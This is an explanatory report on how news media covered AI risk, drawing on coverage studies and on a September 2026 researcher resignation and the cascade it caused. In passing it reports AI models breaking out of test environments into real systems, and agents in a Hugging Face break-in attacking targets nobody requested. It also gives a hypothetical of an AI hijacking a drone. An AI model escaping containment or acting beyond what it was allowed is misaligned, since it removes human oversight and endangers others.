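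Publishers also worry about losing readers. When Google puts an AI-written summary at the top of its results, people have less reason to open the articles behind it. *ChatGPT покрыл 81,4% трафика ИИ-ассистентов* (2026) describes research by the marketing agency Graphite, which found that such summaries now appear in 62% of American Google searches. The same research found that visits from AI assistants to other websites rose by 92% in a year, with ChatGPT accounting for 60% of those visits. News sites may have gained little of that traffic, but their losses are hard to estimate from either number.

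Publishers' commercial interests do not always encourage hostile coverage of AI companies. Some publishers license their articles to these companies, including News Corp, which owns *The Wall Street Journal* and signed an agreement with OpenAI in 2024. Lawsuits and licensing deals both give readers reason to check for bias, but they do not prove it, and reporters at a newspaper that is suing OpenAI may write what they would have written anyway. A direct test would compare how a newspaper's coverage changed after it sued with how coverage changed at newspapers that didn't sue. The large studies of AI news were not designed to do this, although one offers indirect evidence on *The New York Times*.

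### The older complaint that the press was too kind

For most of the past decade, scholars criticised AI journalism for trusting the industry too much. Rasmus Kleis Nielsen, then director of the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at Oxford, brought the evidence together in a 2024 essay, *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*. A study of British news that the institute published in 2018 found that nearly 60% of articles on AI centred on an industry product, initiative or announcement. A third of the sources in those articles came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. Researchers in Canada found that newspapers treated AI more as business news than as science, and quoted few critics.

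The broadest evidence in Nielsen's essay is a review of 30 studies by Saba Rebecca Brause and colleagues. They found that news about AI had grown sharply, and that most of the studies described the coverage as largely positive and framed in economic terms. Nielsen also acknowledged the opposite tendency, citing the independent researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has documented stories that put possible extinction first and, she argues, divert attention from present harms. But he concluded that journalists more often repeated the industry's claims about what AI could do, or would soon be able to do.

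Most of those studies cover the years before ChatGPT, so the essay is best read as a history of that period. João Magalhães of the University of Manchester and Rik Smit of the University of Groningen studied AI coverage from before and after ChatGPT's release, in *The New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and Brazil's *Folha de S.Paulo* between June 2020 and September 2023. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* reports that the coverage showed fascination with systems such as ChatGPT but also doubts about where the technology was going, with governments, companies, experts and citizens struggling over it. All three newspapers compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change.

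Magalhães and Smit still fault the press. The newspapers tended to treat AI's arrival as unavoidable and only its direction as open, which Magalhães says served the interests of the big technology companies. He thinks journalists could have given more space to people who call for radical resistance to the way companies are developing and deploying AI. This is a subtler kind of industry influence than the one Nielsen described, because a journalist can fill an article with warnings and still assume that the companies will go ahead. The study covers only three newspapers and ends in 2023, so it doesn't show how common this attitude is today.

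### Which risks the news reported in six countries

The most detailed count of AI risks in the news comes from *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), a study by researchers at Northwestern University and the University of Amsterdam. They used an AI model for most of the sorting. The study covers English-language articles that outlets in six countries published between January 2022 and October 2024. The researchers started with 921,057 links to articles containing any of 40 AI-related terms, and 178,172 remained after they kept only established news sites. Their software could download 31,252 of those, or 17.5%. The rest were no longer available or were behind paywalls and sign-up pages.

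They then used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to pick out the articles that described an effect of AI on people or society and to summarise each harmful effect in a sentence. This produced summaries of 36,793 harmful effects from 12,385 articles, about three per article. GPT-4o then put each effect into one of seven categories from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which merges 56 earlier lists of AI risks. The table gives the share of each country's articles that mention each type of risk. The columns add up to more than 100% because one article can mention several types.

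| Type of risk | US | UK | India | Australia | Israel | South Africa | All six |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | 37% | 37% | 29% | 35% | 25% | 45% | 36% |
| Malicious use (disinformation, cyberattacks, fraud) | 31% | 38% | 35% | 39% | 35% | 33% | 33% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 20% | 21% | 16% | 20% | 26% | 24% | 20% |
| System safety and failures | 20% | 19% | 15% | 14% | 21% | 18% | 19% |
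| Misinformation | 20% | 18% | 16% | 22% | 15% | 19% | 19% |
| Privacy and security | 14% | 15% | 16% | 17% | 19% | 15% | 15% |
| Over-reliance and loss of personal autonomy | 9% | 11% | 8% | 9% | 6% | 8% | 9% |

Present harms and misuse lead in every country. The system safety row includes extinction, but it also includes chatbots making mistakes, so the 19% overstates how often these outlets wrote about existential risk. The percentages also leave out every article in which GPT-4o found no harm. Fewer than 8% of all 31,252 articles the team downloaded mentioned a system safety risk.

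The differences between countries are less certain than they look, partly because the table's national figures can reflect the coverage of one newspaper. The *Daily Maverick* published 72% of the South African articles, and *The Jerusalem Post* published 71% of the Israeli ones. The South African sample is also small, at 206 articles, which gives the 45% figure a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way. The statistical tests found differences between countries in every category except privacy, but they treat each article as independent evidence, even though many come from the same newsroom.

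The sample is also missing some articles from *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post*, while Forbes, Fortune, Business Insider and CNBC supplied 30% of the American articles. Business outlets write about jobs and markets, which may partly explain why economic harm ranks first among the risks in American coverage.

GPT-4o sorted the impacts well, with an average F1 score of 0.90 across the categories when tested against 300 impacts that the researchers had sorted by hand. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of items a model puts in a category that belong there, and recall, the share of items belonging in the category that the model finds. A perfect score is 1. GPT-4o was less reliable at the earlier step of deciding which articles described any effect of AI, where it scored 0.82, and mistakes at that step carry over into the later ones.

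### Left and right in the United States

Allaham and colleagues also compared the 7,983 American articles by the outlet's political leaning, as rated by the website Media Bias/Fact Check. Right-wing outlets mentioned social, economic and environmental harm in 26% of their articles, compared with 37% for left-wing outlets. Right-wing outlets gave more attention to malicious use (43% against 36%) and to discrimination and toxic content (36% against 25%).

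Right-wing outlets wrote more about discrimination than left-wing outlets did, but they meant something different by it. Their examples included Google's Gemini drawing America's founding fathers as people of colour, and chatbots that they considered biased against conservatives. Left-wing outlets wrote about mortgage software that turned down applicants of colour, and about Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant when police wrongly arrested her after facial recognition software flagged her as a carjacking suspect. Right-wing outlets also accused the left of using AI to censor conservatives, while left-wing outlets accused the right of using it to spread extremist content. Counting these stories together therefore gives a false impression of agreement.

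Left-wing and right-wing outlets also emphasised different safety risks. Left-wing outlets stressed that the systems are unreliable and that users can easily get around their safeguards. Right-wing outlets wrote about systems that might become capable enough to wipe out humanity or take control of civilisation.

The researchers drew these contrasts from examples they chose, not from a count of frames. The right-wing group was also small, supplying about 6% of the American articles, and its largest contributors were Hot Air, NewsBusters and the Daily Caller, which publish a lot of commentary. Fox Business, Forbes and Fortune fall into a separate centre-right group, which mentioned economic harm more than any other (40%). The findings therefore apply more to conservative opinion sites than to everything conservatives read.

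### How much of the coverage is about extinction

An earlier study by the same three researchers, *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), counted existential risk separately. It used the same news database and months, but covered 27 countries and 16,312 articles that reported harm from AI. Societal risks such as job loss and political manipulation appeared in 51% of the articles, and legal and rights-related risks such as privacy violations and discrimination appeared in 33%. Cognitive risks, including over-reliance on AI and damage to mental health, appeared in 14%, and content safety risks, such as sexual deepfakes and hate speech, in 8%. Existential risk ranked fifth of the six categories at 7%, ahead of environmental harm at 2%.

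About one in 14 harm articles mentioned extinction, loss of control or something comparable. The share was highest in Europe and the Middle East (9%), 6.7% in North America, and lowest in African outlets. Right-wing outlets mentioned existential risk somewhat more often than left-wing ones (9.1% against 6.8%), which fits the contrast over system safety in the American articles. Allaham and colleagues concluded that news coverage focused more on harms people could already see than on the dangers of superintelligence that public figures were warning about.

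The ranking relies on error-prone labels, however. GPT-4o scored only 0.60 when checked against 1,060 impacts that two of the researchers had labelled by hand. The researchers then kept only the six categories in which its recall was at least 0.7 and dropped six others, including AI governance and concentrated power. Fifth place is therefore a rank among only some of the impacts the news reported. The 7% could still be about right, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel out. For example, if 100 articles mention existential risk and GPT-4o has a recall of 0.70 and a precision of 0.65, it finds 70 of them and wrongly adds about 38 others. The total of 108 is close to the true number, even though more than a third of the labels are wrong.

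Counting articles also ignores how many people saw them. A front-page report on the extinction statement of May 2023 counts the same as a short item on a minor site. The figure does show that most news about AI's dangers from January 2022 to October 2024 was not about killer robots. But because it is a single average for a period that begins almost a year before ChatGPT's release, it doesn't show how prominent the subject was at its peak or how often it has come up since.

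### Why North American coverage is more cautious

North American newspapers stand out more for their tone than for an interest in extinction. In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) examined the lesson each story teaches instead of counting risks. They searched Factiva, a paid news archive, for articles published between January 2022 and September 2024 by twelve English-language newspapers and news sites in North America, China, India and the Middle East. Factiva includes newspapers such as *The New York Times* and *The Wall Street Journal*, so paywalls did not exclude them from the sample.

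Of the 12,924 articles, 8,924 were mainly about AI. Piper and Pearman used the other 4,000, which appeared in the search results but were about something else, as a comparison. They had GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash state each story's moral in a sentence and reduce it to a few keywords. A story counted as cautionary if its keywords included any of 13 words, such as "risk", "safety", "ethics" or "accountability". North American stories leaned towards words such as "skepticism", "exploitation" and "greed", and away from "progress", "prosperity" and "collaboration".

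Cautionary morals were 15.1 percentage points more common in North American stories about AI than in those from the other regions. To find out why, Piper and Pearman also had the models rate each story as negative, neutral or positive. When they adjusted for those ratings, in effect comparing stories with the same rating, the gap shrank to 5.0 points.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that everywhere in the world 80% of negative stories carry a cautionary moral, and 40% of other stories do. If a third of North American stories are negative, 53% of all stories there will be cautionary. If only one in seven is negative in another region, the figure there will be 46%. The two regions differ by seven points even though their editors treat each kind of story the same way. The ratings explain two-thirds of the real gap in this way, but not the remaining third.

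Piper and Pearman conclude that North American caution about AI mostly reflects newspapers that are more negative in general. Their comparison articles support this, with the models rating 41% of the North American ones as negative, against 15% to 25% in the other regions. North American stories about AI were less negative, at 33%, but still far more negative than AI stories elsewhere, at 13% to 15%.

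The conclusion is tentative for two reasons. First, Piper and Pearman's appendix shows that they asked the models to rate how each story represented AI, not how gloomy the story was overall. A story that represents AI negatively will almost by definition contain a warning about it, so adjusting for the rating may remove some of the caution they wanted to explain. Second, the choice of newspapers may affect the comparison. The Chinese sample includes the state-run *China Daily*, and Middle East AI News' *Global AI coverage is optimistic, but audiences more cautious* reports that Saudi media consistently present AI as an opportunity. The difference may therefore come from unusually cheerful coverage in some of the other newspapers rather than unusually gloomy coverage in North America.

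The study also bears on publishers' conflicts of interest. When Piper and Pearman removed each newspaper in turn, the adjusted gap stayed between 3.9 and 6.3 points, so *The New York Times* alone does not account for it, even though it published a quarter of the North American articles about AI. But North American stories about media, entertainment and law were more negative than those on any other topic except politics, while stories about healthcare, computer chips, retail and finance were generally more positive. The data are consistent with journalists being harsher about AI when it threatens their own trade, but also with journalists simply reporting that AI companies have upset many writers and artists and ended up in court.

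### Tone and visibility since 2025

All of these academic samples end in 2024 or earlier, before the security warnings, share sales and AI break-ins of 2026. The main figures for the later period come from CARMA, which sells media monitoring. CARMA's *Why your AI Messaging is losing its Audience* ends by inviting readers to talk to the company's consultants. CARMA benefits commercially from finding that companies' reputations are changing quickly, so its figures deserve more caution than those of researchers who publish their data, though they may still be accurate.

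| | 2025 | January–June 2026 | July–September 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Articles analysed | 12,000 | 6,006 | 3,481 |
| Markets covered | 37 | 45 | 44 |
| Positive in tone | 57% | 47% | 32% |
| Presenting AI as an opportunity | 72% | 67% | 59% |
| Presenting AI as a risk | 28% | 33% | 41% |

*Perceptions of AI*, CARMA's report on the first half of the year (Sanchis, 2026), puts negative articles at 28%, up from 13% in 2025. Doglu notes that balanced articles rose from 12% in the first half to 32% by the third quarter. Much of the enthusiasm seems to have given way to stories that set benefits beside problems, though opportunity still outweighed risk. The direction is consistent, but part of the change may come from the sample, because the mix of countries changed between reports.

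Anthropic's visibility changed more than any other company's. CARMA's *OpenAI owns the AI conversation* reports that Anthropic accounted for 4% of coverage of AI companies in 2025, against 22% for OpenAI. In the first half of 2026 its share was 17%, just ahead of Google and close to OpenAI's 21%. Amodei's share of the coverage of AI leaders also rose from 4% to 17%, although Musk (30%) and Altman (28%) still had more. Sanchis credits Anthropic's clashes with the US government over export controls and military AI, which she says made its long-standing safety message convincing. News values suggest a simpler explanation, that the conflict itself drew the coverage, since Anthropic had talked about safety for years without getting much.

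Executives still make up most of the people who comment on AI in the news. In Sanchis's chart of these commentators, 30% are chief executives and 25% are other senior executives, compared with 22% for regulators, 14% for academics and 1% for trade unions. (She writes that chief executives alone account for almost half, which her chart does not support.) Unions are nearly absent even though job losses were the largest specific objection to AI in the same coverage, at 13%, behind only a broad category of ethical concerns. CARMA's survey of 6,300 people in 19 countries found that academics were the most trusted voices on AI and chief executives were among the least trusted.

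The risks that newsrooms report change with events. Loss of human oversight was the leading AI risk in coverage in 2025, but cybercrime, misinformation, surveillance and autonomous weapons overtook it in the first half of 2026, as reporters turned to the more immediate stories of the US-Iran war and a run of hacks. Loss of control returned to the news after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, now as something that had already happened. In September, when Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic became a worldwide story, fear and concern made up 38% of the emotional signals that CARMA identified in the coverage, and excitement made up 32%. It was the first time CARMA had found more fear than excitement.

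## How one resignation became a worldwide story in September 2026

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old Briton trained in mathematics, announced his resignation on X on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years on pretraining, the stage in which an AI model learns from vast amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". Two days later, X had counted more than 150 million views of the post. Better-known researchers had given similar warnings since 2023 and reached far fewer people, so the warning alone can't explain the response.

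### From a post on X to the evening news

The AI companies had already had an alarming summer. PBS recalled in its report on Coxon that OpenAI and Anthropic had announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and got into real computer systems. In the week before Coxon resigned, Altman warned officials from the G20 countries that cybersecurity would go very wrong unless people acted urgently. That week Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar also introduced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and to pause model development until a regulator had written new rules. On Sunday 6 September Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that "no one is prepared" for the consequences of continued rapid progress.

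Much of that background appeared in *The Wall Street Journal*'s interview with Coxon, which the Greek newspaper To Vima republished. Coxon had arranged the interview before he posted. He told the reporter, Amrith Ramkumar, that colleagues were using words like "crunchtime" and "endgame" for the period leading up to AI that improves itself, and that by the end of 2027 things "could be out of control already". He had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic because of Anthropic's reputation for safety, and had found its efforts earnest. He now believed that no company could responsibly build AI that outperforms people across many tasks unless governments intervened or the whole industry slowed down.

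Coxon's claim that AI's own developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the end of the 2020s spread widely. The rest of his thread, which the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ printed in translation the next day in *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, is more of an argument. Coxon wrote that many people at OpenAI had not taken the risks to heart. He wrote that staff at Anthropic understood the risks well but expected nobody else to act responsibly, and concluded that they had to get there first. He was hopeful that American companies could agree on a slower pace, but thought preventing a global race might require something as costly as a temporary ban on making models more capable.

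Three of his former colleagues publicly backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems reliably do what people intend), replied that "Jacob is correct" and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on supervising AI systems that may outperform their supervisors, wrote that extinction or something similarly bad could happen in the next few years. He also wrote that senior employees tended to be more worried than junior ones, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). A third safety researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

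Hubinger's 10%, like Amodei's 25%, is a degree of belief that nobody can check. It covers the period to 2036, while Coxon's sentence covers only the period to the end of the 2020s. Hubinger's remark about the missing plan is better evidence, because it describes the present state of work he directs. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, stressed that the remark came from the person responsible for the work, not from a leak or a disgruntled exit. Some reporters mixed up the speakers, and The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* wrongly attributed the 10% estimate to the researcher who had resigned.

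By Wednesday the story was on television. PBS News Hour's *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026) showed the presenter Geoff Bennett discussing it with Ramkumar for seven minutes. Coxon gave an interview to Axios that day and another to the technology magazine *WIRED*, which *Anthropic Researcher Quits* (Gonzales, 2026) described on Thursday. Politicians reacted within about 48 hours. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell", a former British Treasury minister called for a treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed banning the development of "out-of-control" models. The country singer Sheryl Crow told her Instagram followers to take Coxon seriously.

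On Saturday 12 September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which called on companies to increase their models' capabilities more slowly. He argued that AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors, and he cited the break-in at Hugging Face, in which a group of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Coxon's resignation was not one of his reasons. He proposed putting outside evaluators inside each company, then agreeing on standards and limits among companies in democracies, and finally attempting agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

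Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would admit evaluators too, and Elon Musk wrote that Amodei was "right", according to Financial Express' *We must slow the pace* (2026). Hassabis also gave his support. But President Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's state-run *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

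Within a week, the story had grown from one employee's resignation to the question of whether the AI industry should slow down. By Monday 14 September, AI was the top story on all three main American evening newscasts, ABC, NBC and CBS (Bonilla, 2026, *ABC, NBC Evening News Lead with AI Doomerism, CBS Brings Nuance*). *Time* put AI on its cover, and Coxon later appeared on Fox News, where he said that Trump could make "a good solid deal with China".

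### Why this warning travelled further than the others

In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026), Lichtenberg compared Coxon's post with earlier ones. Jan Leike's post about resigning from OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's post about resigning from Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 drew about a million in 48 hours. Coxon's post had passed 115 million on its second day and 150 million on its third, about 150 times the views of Sharma's over a similar period. X counts a view when a post appears on a user's screen, so one person can account for several views and many will have scrolled past, but a gap that large still reflects a real difference in reach.

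Lichtenberg calls Leike's post "nearly identical" to Coxon's, but the two made different claims. Leike criticized one company, OpenAI, for letting safety take "a backseat to shiny products". Sharma wrote in his letter that the "world is in peril" from a series of connected crises, including bioterrorism. Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the 'world is in peril'* called the letter cryptic. Coxon wrote that AI could kill everyone, and gave a date. His resignation may have become a worldwide story partly because he was easier to quote.

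His colleagues' public agreement also helped the story spread. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology, found their replies more shocking than the resignation. Readers could dismiss a man who had just quit as disgruntled, but Hubinger still worked there and had something to lose. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, including Anthropic's co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, had already signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for slowing AI development, but it caused much less of a stir than the three replies on X. The letter used policy language such as "deliberately pacing", while Hubinger wrote "kill all humans", and that difference in wording mattered more than the number of insiders.

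Lichtenberg puts more weight on the public's hostility to the data centres that run AI. Three polling organisations found that American opinion moved from an even three-way split to majority opposition in February and March 2026. By September, 64% of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos survey said that building data centres rapidly was not a good thing, and in two other polls at least 71% opposed having one nearby. The governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, a Republican and a Democrat who had both welcomed the industry, moved to pause or restrict construction over the summer. On this account, Coxon's warning could draw on public anger that did not exist when Hinton gave his in 2023.

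The timing fits only loosely. A majority already opposed data centres in July, when the open letter appeared. People also object to them for reasons that have little to do with extinction, such as electricity bills, which worried 77% of respondents in the Reuters/Ipsos survey. Someone angry about a bill may well be more willing to believe the worst of an AI company, but nobody has shown that the people who shared Coxon's post also opposed data centres.

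The Hugging Face break-in is a better candidate, because it made the danger concrete. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, compared earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground. He thinks the break-in and OpenAI's AI solving the Navier–Stokes problem (a famous open question about the mathematics of fluids) had dried the ground by September. Amodei's essay cites an investigation of the break-in that the research group METR published on 26 August, nearly a month after the open letter, so the public had learned a good deal more by the time the essay appeared.

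Some of the attention was arranged. Lambert notes that the *Journal* had its exclusive before Coxon posted, and that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for forecasts of AI catastrophe, appeared on Joe Rogan's popular podcast the same day. Lambert suspects that Coxon also told advocacy groups in advance and asked them to spread the post. He calls this "opportunistic media coordination", considers it normal, and thinks nobody involved knew how far the story would spread. Advance planning can explain why a major newspaper had the story on the first day, but other campaigners plan their announcements too, so it can't explain 150 million views.

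### What a cascade can and cannot tell

A less flattering explanation is that the post spread partly because it was already spreading. The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described an "availability cascade", in which people find a claim plausible because they keep hearing it, then repeat it and make it seem plausible to others. People who hear the extinction warning from a senator, a singer and the evening news may feel they have three reasons to believe it, although all three got it from the same post. As Lichtenberg points out, a true claim can spread this way too.

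A related idea is the information cascade, which can form even when everyone is careful. The economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch described it in 1992. In a simple example, a warning is equally likely to be sound or false, and people decide one after another whether to believe it. Each person has one private piece of evidence, which points the right way two times in three, and can see what earlier people decided but not their evidence. If the case for and against balances, the person tosses a coin.

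The first person has only her own evidence, so she follows it. The second follows his if it agrees with her decision. If it disagrees, the two pieces of evidence cancel out and he tosses a coin, so the two may or may not agree.

| First person's evidence | Second person's evidence | Chance | What they decide |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right | Right | 4/9 | Both right |
| Right | Wrong | 2/9 | Both right (1/9) or they split (1/9) |
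| Wrong | Right | 2/9 | Both wrong (1/9) or they split (1/9) |
| Wrong | Wrong | 1/9 | Both wrong |

In total, the first two people are both right in 5 cases out of 9, both wrong in 2, and split in the other 2. If the third person sees that they both believed the warning, their decisions favour it by odds of 5 to 2, or 2.5 to 1. Even if her own evidence is against the warning, it counts by only 2 to 1, so she does better to ignore it and join them. The fourth person realises that she would have joined them whatever her evidence was, so he learns nothing from her decision and faces the same choice. The cascade continues in this way with everyone after him.

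When the first two people disagree, their decisions cancel out and the next pair starts afresh. After four people have decided, a cascade has begun in 77 cases out of 81. Each pair produces right and wrong cascades in a ratio of 5 to 2, so about 29% of cascades are wrong, even though everybody reasoned correctly.

A crowd in this model is therefore right 71% of the time, only slightly more often than one person relying on her own evidence, who is right 67% of the time. A larger crowd is no more reliable, because the ten-thousandth believer adds no evidence to that of the first two. If 101 people instead shared their evidence and went with the majority, they would be right more than 99.9% of the time. Coxon's 150 million views are, on their own, no better evidence for his warning than 15 million would have been.

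By the same arithmetic, the public wrongly dismisses a true warning in 2 cascades out of 7, and each person who dismisses it makes dismissal look more sensible to the next. The quiet that followed Leike's and Sharma's warnings is therefore no better evidence that they were wrong than the uproar over Coxon is that he was right.

Lambert's image of drying ground also fits the model. If people start out thinking there is a 30% chance that the warning is sound, one favourable piece of evidence raises that only to 46%, so everyone dismisses the warning whatever they privately know. If they start at 40%, the same evidence takes them to 57%, and they begin to act on it. A summer of AI break-ins could therefore turn general silence into sudden, widespread belief by modestly raising people's starting estimate, without any change in the warning itself.

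The model fits Hubinger and Marks poorly because they were not copying strangers. They had worked with the technology and knew what their colleagues thought. Their agreement is strong evidence for Coxon's claim that people building AI believe it could kill everyone, but weaker evidence for the claim that those people are right. People in one company read the same documents and talk to each other all day, so a cascade can happen there as easily as on X. Lambert, who thinks many of them are out of touch, describes a "religious energy" inside the companies. Senators and singers had little private evidence to add, so their support looks more like the later stages of the model. Cascades are also fragile. In the model, one new public finding as reliable as a single person's private evidence is enough to make people use their own evidence again.

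### What Coxon could not say

Many journalists, including Axios's, called Coxon a whistleblower, but he didn't reveal any hidden wrongdoing. In Axios's *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but feared it would have to cut corners in future. This is hard to reconcile with his post, which said that neither company was acting responsibly, unless he thinks that taking part in the race is irresponsible however careful a company is, as the rest of the thread suggests.

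Ian Krietzberg, who covers AI for Puck News, objected that Coxon had disclosed nothing that was not already public. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear" and predicted that it would lead to terrible policy. Emily Forlini, a reporter at Fortune who quoted both in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026), agreed that he should have brought emails, screenshots or examples of leaders ignoring warning signs. She still valued the post because it might encourage other researchers to speak. She also complained that Coxon didn't say what anyone should do. This is only partly fair, since his thread suggested agreements among companies and perhaps a temporary ban, but he did not say who would write such a ban, how anyone would enforce it or when it would end.

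Coxon had the same trouble explaining the danger itself. On *The Daily*, a *New York Times* podcast, Natalie Kitroeff asked him how AI could wipe out humanity. He admitted that "the concrete scenario is actually a tough question", then suggested that a future version of Claude could hack into a military drone and fly it around killing people, which would fall far short of extinction. Zuckerman, who studies media and helped to organise a conference on attention and democracy, was struck by how hard Coxon found the question. He thought the drone scenario implausible because it seemed to require the US government to connect armed drones to the public internet.

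A route may exist even if no one can describe it. A beginner playing a chess grandmaster can be sure of losing without knowing which moves will beat him, but that confidence rests on the grandmaster's record and on her trying to win. The equivalent evidence for AI would be that systems are becoming much more capable than people and that their aims conflict with ours. Coxon had more to say about the first point than the second. People who have to decide what to do also need to know how the defeat might happen, because a hospital or an air force can prepare for hacked drones but not for an unspecified defeat.

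Zuckerman preferred a suggestion he credited to the AI critic Gary Marcus, that people ask about the probability of dystopia instead of the probability of doom. Marcus was thinking mainly of governments that use AI surveillance to hold on to power. Zuckerman added a chain of events that has already partly happened, in which AI summaries take readers away from news sites, publishers block AI companies from using their articles, and chatbots fall back on worse sources. In an audit of answers about Quebec's election, researchers found that 39% of ChatGPT's voting advice came from one hobbyist's website full of errors. Dystopia is far easier to explain on a podcast than doom, but that is a poor measure of how likely or how bad it is, and the same society could face both.

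### Whom the coverage served

Several critics argued that the press had helped the AI industry. Bode (2026), in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, wrote that doomsday stories make software sound more powerful than it is, prepare the ground for laws that protect established companies, and distance executives from their own bad decisions. He thought they also distract from real harms such as pollution, damage to workers, and automated decisions that make unjust systems worse. In France, the media-criticism site Arrêt sur images published *L'IA va tous nous tuer* (Prévost, 2026), which described the week as a media panic that greatly pleased the industry. Garbage Day, an American newsletter on internet culture, argued in *AI is still boring and also bad and also expensive* that people who worry about AI's power tend not to ask whether it works very well.

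Jeff Jarvis, a veteran American commentator on journalism, argued in a September essay that reporters had chosen the wrong subject and that the real story was the belief system of the wealthy people who run AI companies. He complained that journalists treat "the self-serving heads of companies that make AI as experts". Downes (2026), who quoted the essay in *They're Covering the Wrong AI Story*, found it overstated but "not wrong". In November, Jarvis (2026), in *A glossary for AI cultists vs. us*, objected to a *Politico* headline that used "AI doomers" for the safety campaigners, populists and child-safety advocates who opposed AI companies in the midterm elections. He thinks the term describes the executives, who say that their technology could end humanity and conclude that they should control it.

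Jarvis describes some executives' position well, but not Coxon's, since Coxon wanted the decision taken out of the companies' hands. Bode overstates his case. He wrote that the public had been told that software had gained human-level awareness, but Coxon's thread warns of systems that could soon hack anything and acquire real power, and doesn't claim that they are sentient. Bode's argument that Coxon had offered no evidence that AI was about to kill everyone is stronger. He also wrote on 24 September that nobody was slowing down, but The Indian Express had already reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest model for more than two weeks and that its largest planned training run was on hold.

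Whether fear is good for business is harder to settle. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and was seeking a valuation of $2 trillion, so any story about the power of its models came at a useful time. But Coxon left Anthropic after four months, and its employees have to stay for six before they own their shares. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation", he told Axios. Forlini was therefore right that Coxon's exit protects him from the charge of profiting from Anthropic's share sale, but Coxon did keep his shares in OpenAI, which would also rise if frightening stories impressed investors.

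Coxon also maintained that AI companies were understating their fears, not hyping them. He wrote that many executives and senior researchers phrase things carefully in the press "to sound sensible" but express fear in private. Marks's remark about senior staff supports him, and so, in a way, does Amodei's essay, published four days later. The worst outcome Amodei spelled out was the swarm of agents taking over the internet, which he thought could do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, with worse to follow if AI grew more powerful without safeguards. That is far milder than everyone dying. Amodei may have toned down what he believes, or he may disagree with Hubinger, and an outsider can't tell which. If Coxon is right about private conversations, reporters who relied on official statements had been understating the companies' fears for years.

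Bonilla, writing for NewsBusters, a conservative site that monitors the American press for liberal bias, accused ABC and NBC of echoing "hysterical fears" to help bring about regulatory capture, in which an industry gets rules written to suit its leading companies. He thought CBS had let viewers decide for themselves. Rules could favor the leading companies even if the fears are justified. Amodei wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", and a rule that slowed every company equally would leave the leader in front. Karpf (2026) made this argument from the left in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*. He was willing to suppose that Amodei's worry was sincere and agreed that a commercial race makes the dangers worse, but he objected to letting the company that is winning the race set its speed.

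Like Bode, the conservative site Townhall expected any new law to protect the industry, but it blamed donors more than executives. Its article *The Anti-AI Movement Just Got a TIME Cover* (2026) said that two of the three reporters on *Time*'s cover story, Harry Booth and Billy Perrigo, were affiliated with the Tarbell Center, a journalism fellowship programme. Townhall linked the centre to a network of charities that is supported by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and also funds AI safety work. *Time* reportedly did not disclose this to its readers. Townhall added that Coxon had received a $20,000 scholarship in 2022 from a programme with the same backer.

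Townhall conceded that none of this made the concerns unfounded. *Time* should still have disclosed the connection, which would have taken one sentence and let readers judge the article for themselves. The scholarship is weaker evidence of influence, because it came four years earlier and Coxon spent most of the time since building the models he now warns about, rather than campaigning against AI development.

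Lambert accepts that Coxon was sincere and that many employees of AI companies share his views, but he thinks complete extinction is too unlikely to be worth discussing. He would rather debate attacks on critical infrastructure and biological dangers, which he considers plausible. He also notes that people mean very different things by "existential risk", and he credits Hubinger with at least being clear. His main disagreement with the Anthropic researchers is about self-improving AI. They expect progress to feed on itself until nobody can monitor it. Lambert thinks people, organisations and AI's uneven abilities will continue to slow progress, so that each round of improvement gives less than the researchers expect. He worries that the extinction debate will drive opinion to the extremes, and that people who oppose all regulation will now dismiss every safety concern as the panic of "doomers".

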